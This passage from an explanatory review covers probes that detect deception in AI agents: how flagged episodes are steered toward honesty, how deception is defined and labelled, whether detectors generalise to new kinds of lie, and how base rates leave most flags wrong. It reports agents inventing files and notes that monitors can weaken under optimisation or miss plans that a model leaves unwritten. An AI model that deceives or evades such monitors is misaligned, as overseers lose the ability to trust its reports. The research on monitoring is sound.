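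They also pushed the activations towards the honest average whenever the detector flagged an episode. Of 216 flagged episodes that would have ended in deception, 121 ended honestly instead, so the direction influences behaviour. However, 13 of the 48 flagged episodes that would have been honest became deceptive.

### The problem of labels

Whether these agents were deceptive depends on the definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts behaviour as deceptive if it creates a false belief that leads someone to act in a way that benefits the system, whether or not the system intended this. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Inventing a file could meet the survey's definition even if it was a habit the agent acquired in training.

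An animal can mislead others without thinking about what they believe. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. To distinguish a learned reflex from this kind of deception, a researcher has to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. Few studies of deception probes do this, so their "deceptive" examples may include learned reflexes.

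Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when Smith and colleagues had told it that it was Qwen, but not when they had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was not a lie. They adapted this test from a setting in the collection of lies that Goyal and colleagues used.

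Several ways around the problem work only partly. Researchers can look for statements that a model treats as false instead of for deceptive intent, but they still have to establish what it treats as true. They can rely on a model's written reasoning, but a detector tested on such cases may fail when the model doesn't write down its plan. *The Point of No Return* (2026) takes labels from the rules of five situations, including bluffing and selling a used car. People then don't have to judge whether a move was misleading, but the labels can't show whether the model regarded the situation as a game.

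Even with perfect labels, a detector might not work on new cases. Smith and colleagues argue that it can do so only if different deceptions have some internal mechanism in common. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice the pattern, but the program might have no component for discovered attacks and might find each one through a general search for good moves. If deception arises in the same way, there may be no shared signal to detect. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie would be expected if different lies have little mechanism in common, though a badly chosen training set could also cause it.

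Deception also has no agreed metric. Thursday is three days from Monday, but nobody has established whether leaving out a fact is closer to a half-truth or to a fabrication. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation but doesn't specify distances between these kinds of deception. Until someone defines such distances, nobody can test whether a network preserves them.

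### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of deceptive episodes and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If 1 episode in 10,000 is deceptive, a million episodes include 100 deceptive ones and 999,900 honest ones. The detector flags 95 of the deceptive episodes and 9,999 of the honest ones, so only about 1 flag in 106 is correct.

The published detectors would do worse. An AUROC doesn't determine how many cases a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate, but one can estimate the number by assuming that honest and deceptive cases have normally distributed scores with equal spread. With 1 percent false alarms and the same rate of deception, the results are:

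| Detector | AUROC | Deceptive episodes caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.998 | 95% | 1 in 106 |
| Goyal and colleagues, familiar lies | 0.99 | 83% | 1 in 120 |
| Li and colleagues, without the last seven steps | 0.90 | about 31% | 1 in 320 |
| Goyal and colleagues, new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% | 1 in 2,300 |

Such signals can also weaken when training optimises a model against them.

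A flag can still justify a closer look. In the example, it raises the chance that an episode is deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. If a second detector had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, 47 percent of the episodes flagged by both would be deceptive. Two probes on the same activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because an unusual but honest episode may trigger both. A check of the agent's files and actions is more likely to make different mistakes.
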